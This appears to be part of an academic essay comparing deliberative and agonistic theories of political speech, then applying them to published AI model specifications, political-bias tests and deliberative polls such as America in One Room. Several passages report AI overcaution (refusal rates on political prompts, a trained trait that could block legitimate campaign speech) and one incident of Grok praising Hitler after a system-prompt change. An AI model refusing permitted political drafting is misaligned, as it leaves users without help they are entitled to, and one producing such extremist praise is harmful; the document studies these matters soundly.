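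Russell Muirhead wrote *The Promise of Party in a Polarized Age* (2014) during that deterioration, and he too asks for better partisanship rather than less of it. He thinks Americans are divided over values and interests that no amount of information would reconcile, so appeals to rise above party are mostly futile. He distinguishes low partisanship, in which people care about winning, from high partisanship, in which they care about the goals that winning would serve. He also defends party loyalty because it gives people the patience to stand by a cause through its bad years, but he thinks it becomes a vice when it stops them from seeing facts that embarrass their own side. Muirhead's good partisan can therefore admit that the party was wrong without leaving it, which is useful and rare in political speech.

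### Partisans who owe their opponents reasons

Jonathan White and Lea Ypi (2016) set the most demanding standard in *The partisan claim*, the opening chapter of their book *The Meaning of Partisanship*. They build on Burke's definition of a party as people united to promote the national interest on a principle they share, and distinguish a party from a faction, which serves a particular group or its own leaders. On their account, a partisan claims to advance aims that go beyond any one group's interests or beliefs, acknowledges that others may contest this claim, and tries to persuade others by "reasons that can be generally shared".

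This is deliberately close to Rawls's public reason. White and Ypi use a method Habermas developed, working out the ideals that people's political practice already presupposes, and they explicitly endorse the norms of reason-giving central to deliberative democracy. A tenants' representative who tells the council only what her members need therefore fails both their test and Cohen's.

They also think deliberative democrats need partisans. White and Ypi (2011), in *On partisan political justification*, ask to whom people justify their political views, in what circumstances they develop the justification, and what makes it persuasive. They conclude that partisanship is indispensable for all three. In the rent dispute, for example, an economist may have an excellent case for a cap, but no tenant ever hears it. Party members can repeat that case on doorsteps for ten years, find out which parts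 puzzle people, and keep making it after losing two elections.

The remaining disagreement with deliberative democrats is about changing one's mind. Someone who has joined a cause can't reconsider it from scratch whenever an opponent makes a good point. Ypi (2016), in *Political commitment and the value of partisanship*, accepts that partisans give up some independence of thought and action, and calls this a necessary trade-off for anyone who values political commitment. A strict deliberative democrat would regard this reluctance to reconsider as a failure to listen. Both views have some merit in the organiser's case. If she dropped the cap on Tuesday night because of one objection she couldn't answer, she would let down four hundred households who might have had an answer. But she can't fairly ask the landlords to reconsider their position if she never reconsiders her own.

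White and Ypi have trouble with compromise for a related reason. They look for a position between the sectarian, who rejects every compromise, and the opportunist, who accepts any. Weinstock, in *On Partisan Compromise*, thinks they are too reluctant to allow compromise on principle between parties. Members of the same party constantly compromise with one another, and if they can do so for principled reasons, it is hard to see why they couldn't do the same with their rivals. Weinstock seems right, since a large party may contain people who disagree about rent control as deeply as the organiser and the secretary do.

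White and Ypi are more radical than Rosenblum about existing institutions, which they don't assume work well. They count revolutionaries as partisans, provided they are fighting an oppressive regime. Rosenblum's partisans accept defeat because they trust there will be another election. For White and Ypi, whether a speaker may reject a result altogether thus depends on how just the system is, which is often what the two sides are arguing about.

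Researchers can measure speech against such standards, much as Steenbergen and colleagues did with deliberative ones. In *Democratic partisanship*, Herman develops indicators of cohesiveness and respect for political pluralism in what partisans say. A fierce speech could score well on both if its parts fit together and it respected the existence of other parties.

### Does agonism need the reasons it rejects?

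If partisans can accept deliberative norms, Mouffe's outright opposition to a rational consensus needs a strong defence. Andrew Knops attacked it in "Agonism as Deliberation" (2007), then restated his objection and answered two critics in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (2012). He accuses her of a performative contradiction, a statement undermined by the act of making it, such as saying aloud "I can't speak". Mouffe makes the universal claim that a rational consensus including everyone is impossible, and she offers reasons that are supposed to convince any reader. Knops argues that she therefore relies on the kind of agreement she rules out.

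The charge is less damaging than it looks. Mouffe's thesis is a claim about political orders, so everyone could accept it and still disagree about how to live together. A doctor can likewise argue that no single diet suits everyone and consistently hope that all her colleagues will agree. A speaker can also give reasons without thinking that they will convince everybody, and Mouffe quotes Wittgenstein's remark that persuasion begins where reasons end. Knops has a better case against her general claims about reason. If every way of reasoning belongs to some form of life, hers does too, and Habermasians may fairly ask why it should count against them.

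Fuat Gürsözlü defended Mouffe in 2009 by pointing out that she presents agonism as one more hegemonic project. Within it she can appeal to shared values, because she never says that they bind everyone everywhere. Knops replies that if some agreements are less partial than others, then a least partial agreement must be conceivable, and it would include the interests of all. This doesn't follow, just as the fact that some flat maps of the world distort it less than others doesn't mean that a flat map could avoid distortion. Each political agreement might leave out fewer people than the last, even if every possible agreement leaves out someone. To rule this out, Knops needs more than the fact that agreements differ in degree.

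His other objection is harder to answer. Mouffe needs a consensus on liberty and equality to tell adversaries from enemies, and she needs some way to recognise oppression. Suppose a faction at the hearing wants only property owners to vote on the cap. She would call this a rejection of the common ground, but her own theory doesn't let her say that reason requires the faction to accept that ground. Allyn Fives, Knops's other critic, concludes that she has no standard for telling good political systems from bad ones. Mouffe would reply that deliberative democrats exclude the same people and merely attribute the decision to reason. That may well be an accurate description, but in practice she still needs a better answer than "that is your political decision" when a governing party wants to brand its rivals as enemies of democracy.

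Knops wants to keep much of agonism, treating it as a theory of the stage in deliberation when people discover and contest their differences before they look for a wider agreement. Free questioning already achieves much of what agonists want from contest. Passion matters too, because people who have long been ignored may at first be unable or unwilling to state their case in the dominant group's terms. Yamamoto (2016), in *Beyond the Dichotomy of Agonism and Deliberation*, goes further and calls the dispute between the two schools "a counterfeit opposition".

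That claim is too strong. Knops treats conflict as a stage on the way to agreement, while Mouffe expects conflict to resume after any agreement. Knops would value the organiser's anger to the extent that it eventually helped landlords and tenants understand each other. Mouffe could consider the speech a complete success even if they never did, as long as both sides kept coming to the hearings.

Eva Erman raises a different objection in "What Is Wrong with Agonistic Pluralism?" (2009). She argues that two groups can't have a conflict unless they understand each other well enough to know what they disagree about, so conflict already depends on the shared understanding that deliberative theorists describe. An agonist can concede most of this. Mouffe herself says that procedures work only where people already agree in many of their practical judgements. But two people can share a language, and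 even a list of values, and still be unable to settle what to do.

Erman also complains that Mouffe doesn't explain how enemies become adversaries, and agonists have a weaker answer to this objection. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality that enemies lack, so agonists should explain where that commitment comes from. Mouffe says that arguments alone won't produce it. She wants more institutions and practices that lead people to identify with democracy, and channels through which they can express collective passions without turning their opponents into enemies. This describes the desired result but hardly explains how to achieve it. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024), which compares Mouffe's account with the sociology of conflict, likewise finds that agonists lack a good theory of how conflicts develop.

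Rosenblum's regulated rivalry might help explain how hostile politicians learn restraint inside a parliament. Politicians who lose an election but keep their seats and supporters, and can compete again at the next scheduled election, have a reason to tolerate the winners. After several rounds, they may come to regard the arrangement as fair. But regulated rivalry doesn't explain why people who expect never to win would join.

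### What the organiser may say on Wednesday

Agonists would like most of the speech the organiser has in mind. She could tell her members, "They look at your flat and see an investment. We look at it and see where the children sleep. On Thursday the city has to choose." She gives her listeners two clear alternatives and a group to belong to, and she makes them care who wins. Her scorn for the landlords' demand would lower her score on the Discourse Quality Index, but Mouffe would not object, because a speaker can respect someone's right to make a demand without respecting the demand.

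They would be more critical of some milder lines. Suppose she says, "This isn't about politics. The experts have looked at it, and it's common sense." This is polite and might well reassure a nervous councillor, but for Mouffe it is bad democratic speech because it hides that the council is choosing between people and implies that anyone who objects must be confused. Mouffe has a similar complaint about "No decent person could vote against this", because the speaker turns a political opponent into a moral failure, which leaves the two of them nothing to contest.

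The clearest offence is to deny that the other side is a legitimate opponent. A partisan can say "We're going to beat them" or "If we lose, we'll be back next year." But "They shouldn't be allowed to speak on Thursday" treats the secretary as an enemy, even though he has accepted the same rules as everyone else. Rosenblum would also rule out "If we lose, the vote doesn't count," though White and Ypi might first want to know whether the tenants had a fair vote.

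Agonists have less to say about lying. If the organiser invents two hundred eviction notices, she hasn't denied anyone the right to speak, and nothing in Mouffe's definition of an adversary rules out the lie. White and Ypi can condemn it because she has given her audience a reason nobody could share once they knew the facts. Mouffe could object if the story made tenants hate the landlords enough to want them silenced, but not every lie does that.

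## What do published model specifications assume about political speech, and do the models act on it?

The invented eviction notices are an easier case for OpenAI than for Mouffe. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should by default avoid misleading third parties as well as its user, and the crowd on Wednesday night are third parties. An explicit instruction can override the default, as when a satirist asks for made-up government statistics, but OpenAI warns that people who use the output to mislead others may break its separate usage policies. The same rule forbids the assistant to pursue a goal covertly in what it writes, so an assistant that made the organiser's speech a little less angry without telling her would also break it.

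Most of what OpenAI has written about politics concerns honest speech. The right rule for honest speech depends much more on what one thinks politics is for than the right rule for dishonest speech does.

### What OpenAI means by objective

OpenAI forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasising some viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI reasons that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", so the assistant should help users explore ideas without trying to influence their conclusions.

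How the assistant should do this depends on the question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, it should follow the evidence. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. Few users will object to this exception, but somebody has to decide which moral questions are settled, and Mouffe would want OpenAI to admit that the decision is political. An American company applying the same rules in 1850 might well have treated slavery the way OpenAI treats euthanasia.

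On questions with several sides, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict. Rent control is popular with many voters and unpopular with most economists, so the organiser's side might get more space if the assistant goes by acceptance than if it goes by evidence. A proposal that the city should own most rental housing has few supporters and would get perhaps a sentence. The rule is a sensible way to keep fringe claims out of an encyclopaedia, but it gives the least space to positions that have already lost, and Mouffe thinks that is how an arrangement comes to look natural. Habermas and Cohen would also object, because in their ideal discussion the force of an argument doesn't depend on how many people already accept it.

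OpenAI similarly argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a form of agenda, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". An agonist could make the same argument, and it seems to apply equally to an answer that ranks views by their current acceptance, though OpenAI doesn't take it that far. OpenAI also gives this principle its lowest level of authority, a guideline, which context alone can override.

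OpenAI names scientific objectivity and "deliberative discourse" as approaches that inform its idea of neutrality, but what it takes from them is fairly modest. The assistant should represent significant viewpoints fairly, from reliable sources, without an editorial stance. This makes its role like that of someone writing the briefing booklet for a citizens' discussion, rather than that of a participant. Participants in Habermas's discussion have to say what they really think and answer objections to it, whereas one of OpenAI's approved replies to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" begins "I don't have any opinions on that".

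OpenAI's approved answers aren't always as neutral as its rule. When a user asks whether it is ok to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves a cheerful yes and rejects an answer that suggests using the holiday to reflect on the nation's failings and support causes. The rejected answer is preachy, and the user had only asked for reassurance. But the approved answer calls the celebration "a meaningful way to honor history", which is also a view about the nation. It probably passes as neutral because so many Americans share it.

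### Arguing one side, but to whom?

OpenAI wants the assistant to be balanced by default, but to present a view from any point on the spectrum if someone asks for it. Its approved examples include an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, a critique of OpenAI for keeping its models closed, and a case for Stalin as a good leader, with a reminder that his regime caused millions of deaths. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should reply with arguments, and OpenAI counts it as a fault to say that the user is entitled to their opinion. The organiser can therefore practise debating with the assistant and, in principle, have it write her speech.

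A developer can also make the assistant take one side by default. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it gives that opinion when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where third parties may not introduce biases that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

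The strictest political rule bars the assistant from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups. OpenAI places this rule at the root level, so neither a user nor a developer can lift it. The assistant may write a persuasive speech for Candidate X that addresses voters in general, but not a letter urging 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, or posts that stir anti-government feeling among British 18–25-year-olds "by emphasizing their economic anxieties".

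The last example is close to the organiser's request. She wants to speak to one group, tenants, about their economic anxieties and make them angry at people with more power. She could reply that tenants aren't a demographic group like the ones OpenAI lists, and that her members already support the cap, so the speech would rouse them without changing their views. An assistant could reasonably accept that, or offer her a speech for "a broad audience" instead. In the same passage, OpenAI adds that its usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including political messaging at scale. Read literally, the two documents would allow the assistant to write a campaign speech but prohibit the customer from campaigning with it.

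OpenAI's worry is reasonable, since a system that can persuade could write a different appeal for every voter, and nobody else would see it. But the rule also favours political speech aimed at a broad audience. Cohen asks for reasons addressed to everyone, and Rosenblum's partisans try to win over as many people as they can. Many political movements, however, began when somebody told a particular group that they all had the same trouble and that someone was to blame for it. The assistant can help with that kind of speech only if it can tell organising from manipulation, and OpenAI's examples offer little guidance on how to do so.

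The rule applies even when users ask to be persuaded themselves. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his view. The assistant may mention topics that would interest a parent and give general arguments for the other candidate, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate, though the restriction also makes the assistant a slightly worse opponent for an honest user.

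The Spec also includes an example that may matter to agonists, in which a user asks for a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS. The assistant should refuse and offer to explain the usual recruiting method, which combines an "us vs. them" story with a promise of belonging and pressure to act fast. That description is accurate about ISIS, but it also fits the organiser's speech and a good deal of ordinary democratic politics. The Spec's ban applies only to extremist agendas that promote violence, so it doesn't cover her speech. Still, a model that learned from such examples could come to associate talk of "we" and "they" with danger.

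### What survives in the 2026 version

These quotations come from the 2025 text, and OpenAI reorganised the Spec around its five values a year later. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged. In 2025 these included the most basic limit on political use, a promise that OpenAI would not allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. He also found the order in which instructions override one another fundamentally unchanged. Constantin reports that the update dropped most of the rules on style, but the political rules were not style rules. Some sentences about slavery, proportionate attention or deliberative discourse may nonetheless have been removed.

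The value most relevant to politics is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI understands this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and has added a default on supporting it. The briefing booklet serves understanding and choosing well enough, but a tenant who understands the cap and has made up her mind may need help filling a council chamber. A new default on following relevant social norms could work against giving that help, because rallies and seminars have very different norms and the model has to work out which ones apply.

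In a passage of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the assistant may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what she would decide after reflection as a decision she has already made. OpenAI also warns there against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". So the assistant may tell the organiser that the landlords' secretary could hear about her speech, but if she still wants it angry, the assistant should write it that way.

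### Anthropic's professional

Anthropic pictures Claude more as a professional who serves the public. In their constitution, Askell and colleagues want people across the political spectrum to be able to regard Claude as fair, and ask it to be as reticent as a professional about its own opinions on heated issues such as abortion. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect a whole society in a way that one person could not. They also apply the honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay on request, including a partisan one.

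In the post on political bias that introduced its even-handedness test, Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, keep its facts accurate and complete, represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude should also be able to pass what Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. This is harder than giving both sides equal space, because an answer can devote half its length to landlords' views and still describe only what tenants think those views are.

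An agonist would quickly notice that neutral wording weakens both sides' arguments. The organiser says "eviction" where the landlords' association says "non-renewal", and each word expresses part of that side's case. An assistant that substitutes a third word avoids taking sides but loses what both words conveyed. This does little harm in an explanation, where the organiser can ask for the missing words, but it would be a mistake in her speech.

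The same post lists some of the character traits Anthropic has trained Claude on since early 2024, and several are more restrictive than the behaviours above. One rules out rhetoric that could "sow division", change people's political opinions unduly, or serve as campaign advertising or propaganda. The organiser's speech is about a division between tenants and landlords, so a model that followed this trait literally could hardly write it. The trait is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later election tests, which treat requests for campaign content as legitimate. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it revises the traits regularly, so this one may no longer be in use.

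Another trait is hard to reconcile with deliberative democracy, which depends on people challenging one another's perspectives. Claude is to believe that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives", and that its role is to inform. If the organiser asks for an explanation of the rent dispute and has plainly never considered what happens to repairs, a deliberative democrat would want somebody to raise it. Claude could mention repairs under the rule about completeness, as a fact about the dispute, but under this trait it should leave her to decide whether that fact is a reason to reconsider.

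### Other companies and the federal government

In its published approach to the Gemini app, Google similarly asks for several perspectives on political questions unless the user requests a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. xAI, Elon Musk's company, publishes the system prompts for its assistant Grok. In July 2025 one of these included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that Grok could substantiate. xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok praised Hitler. That instruction departed further from a civil servant's manner than anything else these companies published, but it wasn't agonistic in Mouffe's sense, because an agonist wants opponents to respect each other's standing and has no special interest in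 giving offence.

The American government set out its own definition of neutrality in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. First, models should be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Second, they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts.

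The order applies to what agencies buy and doesn't regulate what the organiser can use at home. It also allows partisan drafting, since a user who asks for a one-sided speech has prompted the judgement herself. Its weakness is that it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma but no doctrine of the right, so a vendor learns much more about which left-wing slants to remove than about right-wing ones. For companies, the political pressure may matter as much as the wording. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic highlighted its neutrality just as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

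### Briefing, reticence and contest

Few of these rules belong wholly to one political theory. Many fit a third model, the civil servant, better than either the deliberative or the agonistic ideal. A civil servant gives ministers of any party the same quality of help and does not reveal how she votes. The table assigns each rule to the ideal it serves best.

| Provision | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
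| Strongest arguments for each position (OpenAI) | Deliberative | Users meet reasons that their own side would not give them. |
| Describing each side's view as that side would (Anthropic) | Deliberative | People can't answer an opponent's reasons until they understand them. |
| No tailored political persuasion (OpenAI) | Deliberative | It favours reasons that a speaker could give to anyone. |
| No steering and no unsolicited opinions (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Civil servant | The assistant serves people on every side and keeps out of the contest. |
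| Neutral terminology (Anthropic) | Civil servant | Neither side's vocabulary becomes the official one. |
| Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence (OpenAI) | Civil servant | It follows the existing state of opinion and research. |
| No encoded ideological judgements unless the user prompts them (executive order) | Civil servant | The tool has no politics until the user supplies some. |
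| Arguing any side on request (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Open to agonistic use | A user can get a one-sided case at full strength. |
| No topic off limits (OpenAI) | Open to agonistic use | Contested questions stay open to contest. |

OpenAI's mention of deliberative discourse therefore suggests more deliberation than its rules require. The assistant supplies material for deliberation but doesn't deliberate, and it has no obligation to bring opponents closer together. The rules also allow more agonistic speech than one might expect, but only when a user asks for a partisan case. A user who doesn't think to ask for one will always get an impartial answer.

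### Same question, opposite sides

Companies can automate some of these checks. Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same contentious topic from opposing sides, such as one to defend the Democrats' healthcare policies and one to defend the Republicans', and compares the answers. Its 1,350 pairs covered 150 topics and included requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A language model acting as grader scored each pair for even-handedness. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The grader also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

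In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic treats those four as roughly level. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The comparison was not quite equal, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that included instructions to behave in the ways being tested, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect the result, so some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may come from the prompt. The companies have since replaced all these models.

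A model could get a perfect score on this test by writing two equally ferocious speeches. Even-handedness in this sense is therefore neither deliberative nor agonistic, and both the organiser and the landlords' secretary could benefit from it. The second measure counts qualifications such as "however" and "although". Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35, Grok 4 in 34 and Llama 4 in 31. Llama added counterarguments almost as often as Grok but was far less even-handed, so adding caveats is not enough to make a model fair. Whether a caveat improves an answer also depends on the request. Steenbergen and colleagues' coders would reward one in a speech, but a user who asked for a persuasive essay may have to delete it.

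Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader, which invites suspicion because it was also one of the models being tested. On a sample of the answers, GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time. This shows that the result doesn't depend much on which model grades, but two models can make the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't mean that conservatives and liberals would find the answers fair.

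The two graders in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* differ most over Llama 4. Anthropic checked the answers by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Suppose the secretary gets a rousing speech and the organiser gets a pleasant paragraph about how housing is a complex issue. Nobody could quote a biased sentence from that paragraph, but the organiser didn't get the help her opponent did.

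Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate in Anthropic's test, at 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.1, 3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and almost zero for Grok. When Meta released Llama 4, it reported that the model refused fewer than 2 per cent of prompts on debated political and social topics. The two figures for Llama 4 may both be right because the companies used different prompts, which is a reason to distrust any single measure of how a model handles politics.

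Anthropic tested Claude only on single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics. These tests don't show whether Claude would stay even-handed during an hour-long conversation with someone who keeps pushing, when an assistant might start to agree with its user.

### When the user is angry

OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, comes closer to that problem. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that runs from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. In a neutral version, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In a charged one, the user says that the country is "being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military. OpenAI wants the facts, coverage and reasoning to stay the same across all five answers, although the model may mirror the user's tone.

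GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** the answer mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the question.
- **Personal political expression:** the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** the answer leaves out or underplays a legitimate view when the user hasn't asked for one side.
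- **Political refusal:** the model declines a political question without a valid reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models did worst, with 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, usually as personal opinions, uneven coverage or escalation. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. If that held for the rent dispute, the organiser's angry questions would draw more agreement than the secretary's.

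OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias. The estimate covers all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, up to one in a hundred of those could show bias.

The two ideals conflict over escalation. Suppose the organiser types, "These landlords are bleeding us dry. What would the cap do?" If the assistant answers that the landlords are indeed parasites and then explains the cap, it has flattered her and told her less than she needed to know. OpenAI is right to mark that down, and Mouffe needn't object, since the organiser asked a question. But a good speechwriter's job is to amplify a client's stance. OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage explicitly exempts one-sided requests, but its definition of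 escalation does not. The test consists of questions rather than drafting requests, so it may never penalise a speech directly. However, training a model to avoid escalation in answers could also make it avoid escalation in drafts.

Both companies designed and ran their own tests. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, checked 16 models from six companies against their makers' published rules. It found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the previous version of Anthropic's constitution 84 per cent of the time on average, and that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's Spec 79 per cent of the time. The five-point gap means little because each model was tested against a different document. On politics, GPT-4.1 did worse on the strictest rule, avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better on the more permissive rules about presenting varied political opinions and refusing without being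 judgemental.

### What the public would change

In 2025, OpenAI also asked about a thousand people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts, then compared their rankings with rankings based on the Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and their disagreements clustered around limits on speech, including political speech.

This fits the wider pattern in the rules, because a company most visibly substitutes its own judgement for the user's when it restricts speech. It doesn't show that the limits are wrong. Someone ranking one answer sees a user asking for a political message and may reasonably wonder what the harm is, whereas OpenAI has to consider a million such messages, each written for a different reader. About a thousand people spread over many countries also can't represent any one electorate. In the Spec it published that October, OpenAI kept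 its ban on targeted political persuasion and said it was exploring ways to let its models handle a wider range of political content.

### Do aligned models prefer calm claims?

None of these tests measures whether a model treats a protester's way of speaking as fairly as a committee member's. A model could serve left and right equally well and still turn every demand from either side into a measured case with reasons. Iurii Kuzminykh argues in a 2026 preprint that aligned models, those trained to behave as people or specifications prefer, favour deliberative forms of claim-making. On this view, the bias concerns the form of political speech and may exist even where the usual tests find none in its content. "A cap would allow long-standing tenants to remain" is a deliberative claim, while "We built this neighbourhood and we're not leaving" makes a similar demand without offering the landlord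 a reason.

According to the companies' own documents, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for avoiding rhetoric that sows division, and OpenAI penalises answers that amplify a user's stance. Sanders's complaint about deliberation therefore plausibly applies to their assistants as well.

Anthropic's results suggest a limit to the claim. Even Opus 4.1, which mentioned the other side most often, did so in fewer than half of its answers, so models can evidently argue one side when a user asks. But a one-sided essay may still be calm, well organised and full of reasons, and the paired-prompt test doesn't measure whether a model can also write a good chant.

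Kuzminykh supports his argument with a probe of three models, which can show very little about models in general. Even if the three were a random sample of all models and all leaned the same way, the true share with that leaning could be as low as 37 per cent at the usual level of confidence. They are not a random sample, since a few companies make most of the assistants people use and train them in similar ways. A probe of this size is useful for showing that the pattern can occur and for working out how to look for it.

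Finding the pattern in more models would also not show that alignment caused it. People mostly give reasons in the essays, news reports and textbooks that models learn from, so a model might write that way before anyone trained it to be fair. To test whether alignment made a difference, a researcher would have to take the same model before and after alignment training and give both versions the organiser's request for a rally speech, the secretary's request for his, and some requests that leave the form open. Readers who didn't know which version wrote each speech could then judge how much of it consisted of reasons and how much of demands. These readers would need to agree in their judgments, and even the designers of the Discourse Quality Index found agreement hardest when they scored how well speakers justified their claims.

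## What do deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies show?

If AI assistants lean towards deliberative speech, it matters how deliberation affects the people who take part. Researchers have studied this for about thirty years in mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen wholly or partly by lot to learn about and discuss a public question. Under the right conditions, participants change their minds about policy and come to dislike the other party less. Those conditions are hard to meet, and a conversation with an AI assistant meets only some of them.

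### From the first survey to the second

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a proper chance to consider it. He doubts that ordinary polls can show this. A citizen whose opinion is one among millions has little reason to study tariffs, and most people don't. In a group of thirteen, each opinion counts for much more, so members have more reason to study the issue.

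*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. For a deliberative poll on rent control in the organiser's city, researchers would first survey a random sample of residents before telling them anything. An advisory committee that included tenants and landlords would check a briefing booklet containing the best arguments for and against each proposal. The researchers would then bring the residents together, usually for a long weekend, and assign them at random to small groups. In each group, a trained moderator would make sure that the arguments on both sides came up, without hinting at her own view. The group would also agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Before going home, everyone would answer the original questionnaire again, in private.

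A deliberative poll surveys participants before and after they discuss an issue, so researchers can see how each person's view changed. The groups don't take a show of hands or have to agree on anything. Where possible, researchers also survey a control group of people who stay at home, so that they don't mistake the effect of that week's news for the effect of the discussion. A citizens' assembly usually meets over several weekends and has to produce recommendations, which is useful to a government but puts more pressure on members to go along with an emerging majority.

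### A weekend in Dallas

The best-known deliberative poll, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019, a few months before the presidential primaries. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from around the country to take part and another 844 people as a control group. All but three of the 526 stayed to the end. From Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, the participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, alternating between groups of about thirteen and plenary sessions with experts. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event.

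Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats and at least 15 per cent of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of the rating scale, and most people in each party who took a position were on the same side as the party's extremes. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers count 20 of the changes as statistically significant when compared with the control group, whose views barely moved.

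The table gives average ratings before and after for six of the 26 proposals. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from what the averages imply.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
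| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Fund a savings bond for every child born | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

In most cases, the gap between the parties narrowed because one party moved a long way towards the other's position. Republican support for resettling fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democrats became more opposed to the idea. Democratic support for the child bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent, and most of the few Republicans who had supported it no longer did. Democrats had begun to worry about the national debt, and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different costs.

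A deliberative democrat can welcome that, provided the arguments that moved people were good. Someone with Mouffe's suspicions would want to know who was missing when people heard those arguments. The sample included only registered voters, so it had no undocumented immigrants, although many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances without papers.

Participants with the strongest views, those who had answered 0 or 10, also shifted inwards, on average, on all 26 proposals. Some movement in this direction was to be expected, since a person at 10 can only stay there or come down. But people at the ends of the scale in the control group had the same limit, and the participants moved significantly further than they did.

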